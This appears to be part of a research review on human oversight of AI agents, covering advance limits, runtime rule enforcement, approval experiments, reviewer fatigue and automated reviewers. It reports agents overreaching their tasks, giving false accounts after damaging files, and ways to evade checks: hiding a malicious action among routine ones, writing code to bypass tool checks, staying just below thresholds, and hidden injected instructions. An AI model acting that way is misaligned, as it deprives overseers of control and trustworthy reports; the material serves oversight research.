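| Oversight requirements legitimise faulty systems | Agencies with such requirements reject or withdraw faulty systems at least as often as similar agencies without them |

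Hour-long experiments can't test the claim that skills decline, because the decline should take months to appear. The claim about understanding is easier to test. *PASTABench* contains 1,139 multi-step sequences with human-verified reference points, and researchers could give the sequences to human overseers instead of programs. The argument about institutions will be the hardest to test, because agencies seldom publish lists of the systems they decided not to buy.

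## The view that people should set limits beforehand and software should enforce them

Some researchers argue that people should exercise most of their judgment before an agent is switched on, when its deployer has weeks to think, because a reviewer may have only eight seconds to judge each action of a busy agent. Under this approach, people decide what the agent may do, how much money it may spend, which data it may use and when it must stop. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, and people revise them in light of the results.

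Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency. Nobody can correct the braking as it happens, but a person who can adjust the distance at which the car brakes still influences what it will do. They call this control anticipatory, as opposed to watching the car in real time or reviewing its logs every week.

### The agenda an agent works under

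*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea through the example of a research-group leader whose agent manages her correspondence. It drafts replies and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She would gain little from the agent if she approved every item, but she would find some problems too late if she only reviewed the overall pattern now and then. In one case, the agent has a decent reason for every meeting it declines, such as a calendar clash, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students, who tend to ask at short notice. She takes supervising students seriously and would object, but she could not detect the pattern from any single refusal.

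Baum and colleagues conclude that reacting to an agent's actions, one at a time or in bulk, is not enough. They say the leader must also write down her commitments in a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda has four kinds of content, illustrated here with the invented hiring agent.

| Part of the agenda | What it settles | With the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which goal wins in a conflict | Fill ten interview slots by Friday, but read every application first |
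| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, tools and data it may use | It may open applications but not search social media |
| Considerations | Values and norms for cases that the rules don't settle | A career break says little about ability |
| Escalation triggers | When it must hand over to a person | It stops if it can't interpret a qualification |

Managers also set goals in advance and check the results afterwards. But an employee picks up much of what a manager leaves unsaid, and the manager can ask whether the employee understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that neither the employee's inference nor the manager's question has a reliable equivalent with an agent, so its principal has to spell out more. They don't expect the principal to list everything at the start. The leader reads what the agent did, notices that she cares about students more than her agenda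 suggests, and revises the agenda for the next round.

This cycle makes three demands on the system:

- **Articulability:** the system can represent reasons that have exceptions, and not only a closed list of rules.
- **Inspectability:** a person can compare the agent's record with the agenda and see patterns across many actions. A million justifications that nobody has time to read would not qualify.
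- **Modifiability:** changes to the agenda take effect reliably and soon, without retraining the model each time.

Baum and colleagues doubt that today's agents meet these demands in any serious sense. They argue that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and can't yet have it, organisations should postpone using them. Bainbridge gave similar advice about industrial plants whose failures nobody could stop in time.

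### How well this fits Article 14

Baum and colleagues match their demands to the abilities that an overseer must have under Article 14(4) of the AI Act.

| Demand on the system | Ability in Article 14(4) |
|---|---|
| Inspectability | (a) Understand the system and monitor it for anomalies |
| Articulability | (c) Interpret the output correctly |
| Modifiability, plus software that hands control to a person | (d) Disregard or override the output, and (e) stop the system |

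The mapping omits point (b), awareness of automation bias. This matters because someone who reads an agent's justifications every Friday can defer to them as easily as someone who approves actions one at a time.

Points (d) and (e) of Article 14 fit less well than the others. Point (d) concerns overriding the system "in any particular situation", and a better agenda next week doesn't help an applicant the agent is rejecting today. Baum and Laux accept that advance limits shape the decision process rather than the individual decision. They also define an overseer as someone prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene. Advance limits therefore seem to satisfy Article 14 only if a person can also step in while the agent works. In the mapping, the software that hands over control has to let them do so.

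Baum and colleagues expect the deployer to write the agenda by default, and suggest that this could fall under its duties in Article 26. The provider would have to build a system that can follow, record and update an agenda, and might supply a default one. They leave open whether a deployer that writes its own agenda could "substantially modify" the system and so take on the provider's duties.

Their account also covers only a single person supervising agents, and they acknowledge that it needs more work before it can apply to institutions. This is a large gap, because most deployers are organisations. An employer would have to decide whether the hiring agent's agenda reflects the commitments of the recruiter, the HR director or the manager with the vacancy.

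### Checking each action against the sequence so far

An agenda has no effect unless something holds the agent to it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe software that could do this. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, and it uses as its illustration a product from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. The software works in four steps:

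1. The agent proposes an action, and the software holds it.
2. The software looks up the agent's registered purpose, what it has done so far in the task, and relevant facts about the organisation's other agents.
3. Each rule gives the action a score from 0 to 1, intended as the probability that the action would break that rule.
4. The software combines the scores. Depending on the result, it lets the action go ahead, blocks it and ends the task, or pauses to give the agent a hint or ask a person.

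The software can keep a short running record instead of rereading the whole history each time. This record might include the most sensitive data the agent has opened, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps so far.

Suppose a consultancy's agent is preparing a market report. It may read client records and email an outside printer, but client data must not leave the company. The consultancy rates data from 0 (public) to 4 (most secret) and gives client records a 3. Its rule scores each outside message by dividing the highest rating of any data the agent has opened by 4. The software sends messages that score from 0.3 up to 0.9 to a person and blocks those that score 0.9 or more.

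| Proposed action | Highest rating opened so far | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public market figures | 0 | 0 | Goes ahead |
| Email the printer to ask about deadlines | 0 | 0 | Goes ahead |
| Read client records | 0 | 0 | Goes ahead |
| Email the finished report to the printer | 3 | 0.75 | Goes to a person |

Both emails use the same tool and go to the same approved address, so a list of permitted tools would allow both. An instruction in the agent's prompt would make a leak less likely, but couldn't prevent one. A reviewer who saw only the last request would have little reason to refuse it.

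If several rules apply, the software combines their scores:

combined score = 1 − (1 − score A) × (1 − score B) × …

If a second rule, which becomes stricter as a task gets longer, gives the last email 0.2, the combined score is 1 − (0.25 × 0.8), or 0.8. Scores can also add up in unwanted ways. Ten rules that each give an action 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which sends the action to a person even though no single rule would have. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules without enforcing them at first, to see what they would stop. They also admit that nobody has yet checked such scores against real violation rates, so the scores are closer to severity ratings than to probabilities.

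Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as a step that a rule can require in the sequence. One of their example rules blocks a high-risk agent from sending external messages unless the sequence contains an approval. Read literally, this rule would let the agent send every later email once someone had approved the first, so a working version would have to tie each approval to a particular action.

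The consultancy's rule is also crude, because it depends on what the agent has opened, not on what the email contains. Once the agent has read client records, even a thank-you note to the printing company needs a person's approval. The hiring agent could hardly work under this rule, since its job is to read personal files and then email outsiders.

Rules can be more precise if they refer to data the agent found earlier. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working rule engine, built at Google, that allows this. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It can then pay only a sender on that list, and only an amount on it. A similar rule could let the hiring agent write to applicants only at the address in the application it has just scored.

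### Showing approvers the consequence

When the software refers an action to a person, that person needs to see why it might be a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but sending the raw rows would break the user's instruction to send only the totals.

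The proposed screen repeats the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact file and recipient. One sentence above the buttons describes the consequence, which is that an attachment built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events this sentence is based on. The software relies on its own record of which data each file came from, not on the agent's account. It leaves the reviewer to judge whether the transfer is a violation.

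Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four displays to decide on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
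| The details, the restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of reorganising that information is less certain, because only 20 people used each display. After statistical adjustment, the plausible effect of reorganising ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than with the log to 4 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. Half the requests the volunteers saw contained a violation, whereas a real overseer might see one violation a month and get used to clicking "approve".

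Better review also takes longer. If each case took 33 seconds instead of eight, the fleet of 50 agents described earlier would need about 1.7 reviewers for its escalated actions instead of 0.4.

The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models, this reduced the runs in which an agent did something forbidden from 110 of 240 to 13, and the legitimate tasks completed from 214 of 240 to 206. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should settle the clear cases and people should decide those for which the software has too little evidence.

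### What rules fail to anticipate

Some limits are hard to write as rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts rules by whether they depend on the current action, earlier events, timing or the meaning of free text, and finds that this kind of checking can't handle meaning. A rule can stop the hiring agent from sending two rejections to the same person, but not from sending an insulting rejection. The engine that Tiffany and colleagues built uses a language model to answer narrow yes-or-no questions about meaning, but the model can make mistakes.

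A rule can also fail because the relevant fact is missing. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) examines actions that look proper and that the user wants, but that break company policy because of a fact the agent can't see. For example, an agent might send a price list to a long-standing contact who joined a competitor last week. Giving the enforcement software access to such facts helps, but then somebody has to keep them up to date.

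Agents can get around rules too. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent that can run code could write its own program to send email and bypass the checks on the official tool. They advise deployers to restrict such agents or confine them to a closed environment. They also accept that an agent with a long memory and access to its scores might learn to stay just below the thresholds.

Baum and colleagues reply that an agenda need not anticipate everything, because people revise it after seeing what it missed. They also suggest testing drafts in simulated runs before using them. This is a good answer for mistakes that people can correct, such as a postponed meeting, but a weaker one for the hiring agent, which could reject hundreds of people before anyone notices the gap. Triggers for unfamiliar or uncertain cases would catch some of these rejections, provided that the system recognises the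 cases as unfamiliar.

### What strict limits cost

Limits that forbid almost everything make an agent safe but useless, but the available tests suggest that well-fitted limits reduce its usefulness much less. Tiffany and colleagues compared agents restricted by their engine with unrestricted ones. On 97 short tasks, the restricted agents completed between one and five fewer, depending on the model. On a set of longer tasks, the success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. Some failures occurred because rules matched the wording of a request too strictly. For example, one rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

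In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), eight models attempted 644 tasks with limits that no software enforced. At least one attempt succeeded within the limits on 86% of the tasks, while on only 5% every successful attempt broke a limit. The limits therefore rarely made a task impossible. On average, however, only about a third of the attempts at a task succeeded within the limits, which is a reason to enforce limits instead of relying on agents to keep to them.

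The rules give only partial protection. Tiffany and colleagues also examined what an attacker in full control of the agent could still do under them. The rules blocked 93–95% of attacks on the short tasks, but only 62–85% on the longer ones.

These results also raise a problem for the claim that people should set the limits. In the *Sapien* tests, a language model wrote a new set of rules for each task, and no person checked them. Tiffany and colleagues reasonably argue for tailoring the rules, because a fixed rule for a general-purpose assistant must either permit payments, which makes theft possible, or forbid them, which blocks legitimate refunds. But a company whose assistants handle thousands of different requests a day can't have people write rules for each one. It would face the same shortage of reviewers, only earlier in the process.

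The problem is much smaller for agents with one job. An employer can write rules for its hiring agent once, test them and reuse them for many vacancies, and a company can do the same for a refund agent. Setting limits in advance therefore seems most promising for repetitive work, although experiments would have to show how well people write such rules.

### When a company calls its settings "oversight"

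A company could choose a few settings when it buys an agent, file a record of them and call this human oversight. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes the ability to intervene in a system from merely reconfiguring it. There is also a legal objection, because Nannini and colleagues interpret Article 14 as requiring effective oversight while the system is in use, not just a design that makes oversight possible. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the article as requiring that a person can override the system, but not that a person is present. These readings are compatible, and together they mean that nobody has to watch a hiring agent all day, but somebody must be able to stop it and know when to do so.

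Baum and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "oversight theatre". They reply that a real agenda gives reasons, that somebody checks the agent's record against it, and that the agenda's owner must answer for harm within their role even if they did nothing wrong. They concede that this makes a pretence easier to recognise but doesn't prevent it.

Baum and Laux offer a more practical test, in which advance limits differ from ordinary design if they target a system already in operation, fit a particular deployment, and remain open to revision after somebody inspects the results. An auditor could ask the employer which of the hiring agent's records somebody had read, what they changed as a result, and why. If the agent has rejected 20,000 people and its limits have not changed since the first day, the employer should have to explain why no change was needed.

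Supporters of advance limits generally want to combine them with live intervention. Baum and colleagues do this through escalation triggers. People decide beforehand when the agent must call them, and they use what they learn from those cases to improve the agenda. For example, the research-group leader could have the agent pause once students account for half of the week's declined meetings. The software would track the share, and she would decide which meetings to restore. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners similarly advise organisations to combine strict limits on agents' privileges with continuous monitoring and human oversight.

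The combination is more convincing than advance limits alone and needs far fewer people than approving every action. But it still depends on reviewers judging the escalated cases well, and even with the best display Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

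## Do people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them?

Prior approval, escalation and advance limits all require a person to accept or refuse at least some actions. Researchers ran several experiments in 2026 to test how often people refuse the ones they should. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three designs. Overreach is an action by an agent that goes beyond what its user asked for or authorised.

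### A simulated day with 18 actions

Yan's results cover 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day, in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions belonged to these tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages. Participants used one of three designs:

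- Approval of every action, in which the participant allowed or denied all 18.
- Automated review with escalation, in which a language model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant. The ten included all seven cases of overreach.
- Standing rules, in which the participant first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

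| | Approval of every action | Automated review with escalation | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People asked to approve every action still accepted 40.3% of the overreach. They weren't approving everything, since they accepted a much larger share, 94%, of the actions the tasks required. They took about eight seconds per action, the same review time assumed earlier for the fleet of 50 agents.

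People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules cut the number of requests by about 40% but saved only about 13 seconds, which could be due to chance. The saving might grow over weeks of use, because people write the rules only once.

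With automated review, the model flagged every case of overreach and participants had eight fewer requests to deal with, but they still approved nearly half of the overreach. This matters for any design that relies on escalation, because better flagging would not have helped the participants.

### Most people's rule was "ask me first"

Supporters of advance limits did not know whether people would write good rules. Yan's participants mostly postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

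The 35 participants faced 245 cases of overreach. Their rules automatically blocked 31 of these and let 15 through. The remaining 199 went to the participants as requests, and they approved 133. Participants in this group therefore explicitly approved about 90% of the overreach that went ahead.

The approval rate of 66.8% is not directly comparable with the 40.3% in the first group. Participants who objected to a whole category could write "never" and see no requests in it, so the remaining requests went disproportionately to more permissive people. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since the total of 40% includes everything that "never" rules stopped. People may have relaxed because they believed their rules already protected them, but Yan's data can't test that. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so an overseer's sense of control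 is a poor guide to how much the overseer catches.

Participants missed their clearest opportunity to block overreach in the private-information category. Both actions there were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything legitimate, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't know what would come up that day, and a broad ban might well have blocked useful actions on another day. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular person after the user has approved several, and a short countdown before reversible actions so that the user can cancel them.

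This is weaker evidence against the rules an employer might write for a hiring agent. The participants had four broad categories, a few seconds for each and no chance to revise, whereas an employer can test its rules on old applications before relying on them.

### Was the overreach harmful?

Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks did not call for it. This makes the results easy to score, but such an action can be harmless, and some users may have welcomed it.

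| Overreach | Approved: every action | Approved: automated review | Approved: "ask" rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
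| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The phone call to the airport raises the averages because it is hard to object to. Excluding it, people who were asked to approve every action accepted 32% of the overreach, and people with "ask" rules accepted 61% of the overreach they saw. Those are still high rates for reading bank records and deleting files permanently.

People's decisions also did not always match what they had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions. In the group with rules, 56 later requests matched an action to which the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may not have been paying attention.

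Participants in the experiment received $10 for about 11 minutes and could not lose real money or files. People might read approval requests more carefully when an agent has access to their own bank account, but they might also read them less carefully after a month of using one.

Also, only the first round of participants was randomly assigned to the three groups. Yan then recruited more people just for the group with rules, because it was smaller than the others. Among first-round participants, the rules group still blocked 25 points less overreach than people who approved every action, so the later recruits don't seem to explain the result. But only 16 first-round participants had written rules.

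### One dangerous command in a long session

More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, but a real overseer might go a week without seeing any. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment closer to that situation. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the vendor recorded the tester's decision.

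The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused it about 17% of the time when it came early in a session and about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer as the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong. Part of the decline over the session could be because the testers who got through 50 requests were the fastest clickers from the start. Even so, the catch rate is so low that these biases would have to be large to explain it.

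| Experiment | Bad requests among those shown | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description only | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 14% |

People caught the least where bad requests were rarest, which fits Bainbridge's argument about watching for rare failures. But the experiments also differed in participants, tasks and what counted as a bad request. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would have to run the same task with different numbers of bad requests.

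Approval rates from everyday use are harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. These rates don't prove that users approve requests without thinking, because if only one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Plan rejections are more informative. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently do engage with proposals that describe a whole piece of work. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

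### How more review can make a system less safe

If reviewers tire, every harmless request they read leaves them less able to catch the next harmful one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. A program gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a fixed capacity, and then gets worse by two percentage points with each further review, down to a floor of 20%:

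chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, of which 10 are harmful and evenly spread, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. If the reviewer sees all 100 actions, the chance of catching a harmful one falls to 30% by the sixtieth review and to 20% by the sixty-fifth, where it stays, so the reviewer catches only about five of the ten. If a filter instead selects 40 actions that include nine of the harmful ones, the reviewer is fresh for most of the 40 and catches between eight and nine harmful actions.

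| Actions sent to the reviewer | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

When more actions are sent for review, the filter misses fewer harmful ones but the reviewer misses more. The best rate is somewhere between sending very few actions and sending them all, but only if the filter is good. If the 40 selected actions included just five of the harmful ones, about 5.4 harmful actions would go ahead, slightly more than if the deployer sent everything for review.

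Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model supplied most of the risk scores. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions for review. Under that policy, 42% of the dangerous actions went ahead, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72% for review, and 22% of the dangerous actions went ahead, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything. The safest policies still sent the reviewer most of the actions because the filter was weak.

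An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In the model, if a cautious filter refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, such an attack has a 40% chance of success after 50 routine actions. A filter that refers 26% keeps the reviewer fresh for about the first 100, but a patient attacker can send more.

Turan says these results are about a simulation model and follow from its assumption that reviewers tire. No real person reviewed anything in the simulation. The labels are also debatable. When Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, the "pragmatic" one called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the "cautious" one called only 45 safe.

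Anthropic's experiment partly supports the assumption, since its testers did get worse over a session. But in Turan's model a fresh reviewer catches everything, while Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so most of their misses had little to do with fatigue. Sending fewer requests should help reviewers who start out reading carefully, but it won't do much for those who never read the requests. The model also leaves out breaks, so it may underestimate how many requests a reviewer can handle if they recover during them.

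### How developers supervise their own agents

Experiments control what people see, but usually give them somebody else's task. Surveys and interviews cover people's own work, but rely on self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called checking and approving each request "exhausting".

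Three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly two-thirds said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to decide which requests to check closely, and it resembles a good escalation rule. But it depends on the request looking dangerous or out of place, and on people understanding the agent. Respondents' answers about their understanding conflict, since 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% had sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

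Other surveys found similar trade-offs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that most thought agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 developers, most of them very experienced, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two others wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

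Dhanorkar and colleagues found in their interviews that when a developer asks an agent to fix one mistake, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again. If a review takes 20 minutes and the code needs three rounds of fixes, the developer spends 80 minutes on four reviews and is more tempted to skim each time.

Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by watching people work, but being watched may change what people do. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers brought their own tasks and thought aloud as they supervised an agent in sessions of about 40 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that this setup may have changed how participants worked, and it most likely made them more attentive than they would be alone.

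#### What the usage records add

Records of real use avoid both problems because they show what people did when no researcher was present. Using such records, Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve more automatically but also interrupt more often.

This is less reassuring as evidence of oversight given why users interrupted Claude. Anthropic had Claude sort a large sample of the interruptions by reason. Most commonly, in 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions will have prevented harm, but many look like users were just guiding Claude towards a better result.

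A change in how often people interrupt an agent can also have more than one explanation. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because less went wrong. The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness, because people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who stopped after ten.

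Anthropic also found that people were less involved in harder tasks. On its developer platform, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people are less involved in the tasks where mistakes would be hardest to see afterwards.

Developers also write standing rules, but theirs allow too much, whereas the rules Yan's participants wrote decided too little. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking for approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. These developers had answered so many approval requests that they wrote rules to stop them.

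Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started with the automated reviewer by default. Many users will therefore rarely see an approval request, so later usage figures will be weaker evidence of how people handle them.

### Reports of damaged files

Usage records seldom show whether an approved action did damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks that would work or weaknesses that might be exploited.

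Problems with human review were among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a request that did not explain what the command would do (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is inside the script. One agent asked to run a dense line of shell code to replace one word in a file. Paying attention would not have been enough in these cases, because the screen didn't show the information the reviewer needed.

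Where the reports described the agent's behaviour after the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account of events in 11%. Most affected users noticed the harm at once, about 10% discovered it later, and 8% had still not noticed it when a security researcher described the problem.

These reports are good evidence of how oversight fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because people publish an account when an agent wipes their disk but rarely when they refuse a bad command. The 80 cases also don't prove that automatic approval is riskier. They make up 28% of the reports, and Anthropic's experienced users use automatic approval in more than 40% of their sessions, so it might account for many reports just because it is common.

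### Errors that look like success

Whether an error is visible may matter more than how hard the overseer tries. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, defective code that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed them. The researchers tracked participants' gaze, clicks and heart rate.

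Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Many checked the code, but with general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some found evidence of the problem and misread it. Their activity logs would have looked like those of a diligent review. Regulators who want to use time spent or files opened as proof of oversight could therefore detect a reviewer who did nothing, but not one who checked the wrong thing.

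In interviews before the experiment, some people said they had stopped checking after a run of good results. Another recalled starting to verify things again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". Visible failures seem to keep people alert, so an agent that rarely makes obvious errors may get the least scrutiny for hidden ones.

### Decisions about people

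None of the participants in these experiments were asked to check an AI system's decisions about other people, the focus of most oversight laws. The closest evidence is the European Commission's experiment, in which hiring and lending professionals followed an unfair system as readily as a fair one. But that experiment tested a system that gave recommendations, not an agent that was about to act.

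A wrong rejection by the hiring agent is much like a silent defect, because the email is polite, the score looks normal, and no test fails. A reviewer has to read the application to spot the error, whereas a command to delete a database is recognisably dangerous from its text alone. But recruiters know their field, while Yan's participants had no special knowledge and Anthropic's testers were working on code they didn't own. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that recruiters catch either 60% or 14% of errors.

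The experiments give some reason to expect reviewers to catch more errors in appeals than in routine approvals. A recruiter in Colorado who reopens a contested case knows that somebody thinks the decision is wrong, has that person's evidence, and will find errors in a fair share of such cases. These conditions are closer to those in the experiments where people caught more than half of the bad requests than to those in a long session with only one dangerous command.

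### Designs that raise detection

One design has clearly improved detection in an experiment. Hossain and colleagues' screen showed reviewers both the facts behind a request and its consequence, and most of the gain came from the added facts. This agrees with the file-damage reports, in which users approved commands whose effects they couldn't see, and with the finding that people notice failures when something on the screen reveals them.

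Yan's experiment also tested standing rules, which made detection worse, and accurate escalation, which left it about the same. Both designs changed the timing of requests, but the requests used the same plain description in every group.

Zhong and colleagues propose that users decide after the agent has acted. Their system holds the agent's file changes in a temporary area, and the user reviews the actual effects before making them permanent. A user would then see that a script had altered the login settings, even though this wasn't apparent from the original command. In tests with hidden damage, the agents themselves noticed and reversed it in 8 of 11 tasks. A separate experiment is needed to test whether human reviewers also catch more this way.

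All the evidence for better displays comes from short sessions in which bad requests were common. A deployer could plant test cases to find out whether the benefit lasts. If the refund shop added one test case a day to its overseers' 80 cases, it would have 60 results after 60 working days. Sixty results would be enough to tell whether its overseers perform more like Yan's participants or Anthropic's testers, but too few to distinguish a 54% catch rate from a 60% one.

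## Can software do the checking, and does that count as human oversight?

In the experiment where paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, which blocked 89% of them. An automated reviewer is a program, often an AI model, that judges an agent's actions in place of a person. Even if the program is very accurate, a deployer that relies on it could still fail the legal test for human oversight.

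### How an automated reviewer sorts actions

Auto mode lets some actions through without a check, such as reading and searching files, because this changes nothing, and editing files inside the project, because developers can restore earlier versions. A language model checks most of the rest, such as system commands and web requests, against more than 20 blocking rules, a few exceptions and what the user asked for. In one case from Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is meant to block that kind of deletion, because the job could belong to somebody else.

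The check starts with a quick yes-or-no pass that errs on the side of blocking, and a slower pass then re-examines only what the first one flagged. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files the agent read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the checking model to a bad decision.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

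*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox, a closed area in which the agent can work freely. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. The agent finds another way to do four of those seven, so the user has three requests to answer instead of 720. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent gains no new permissions, but a program now answers the requests that used to go to a person.

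### Missed actions and false alarms

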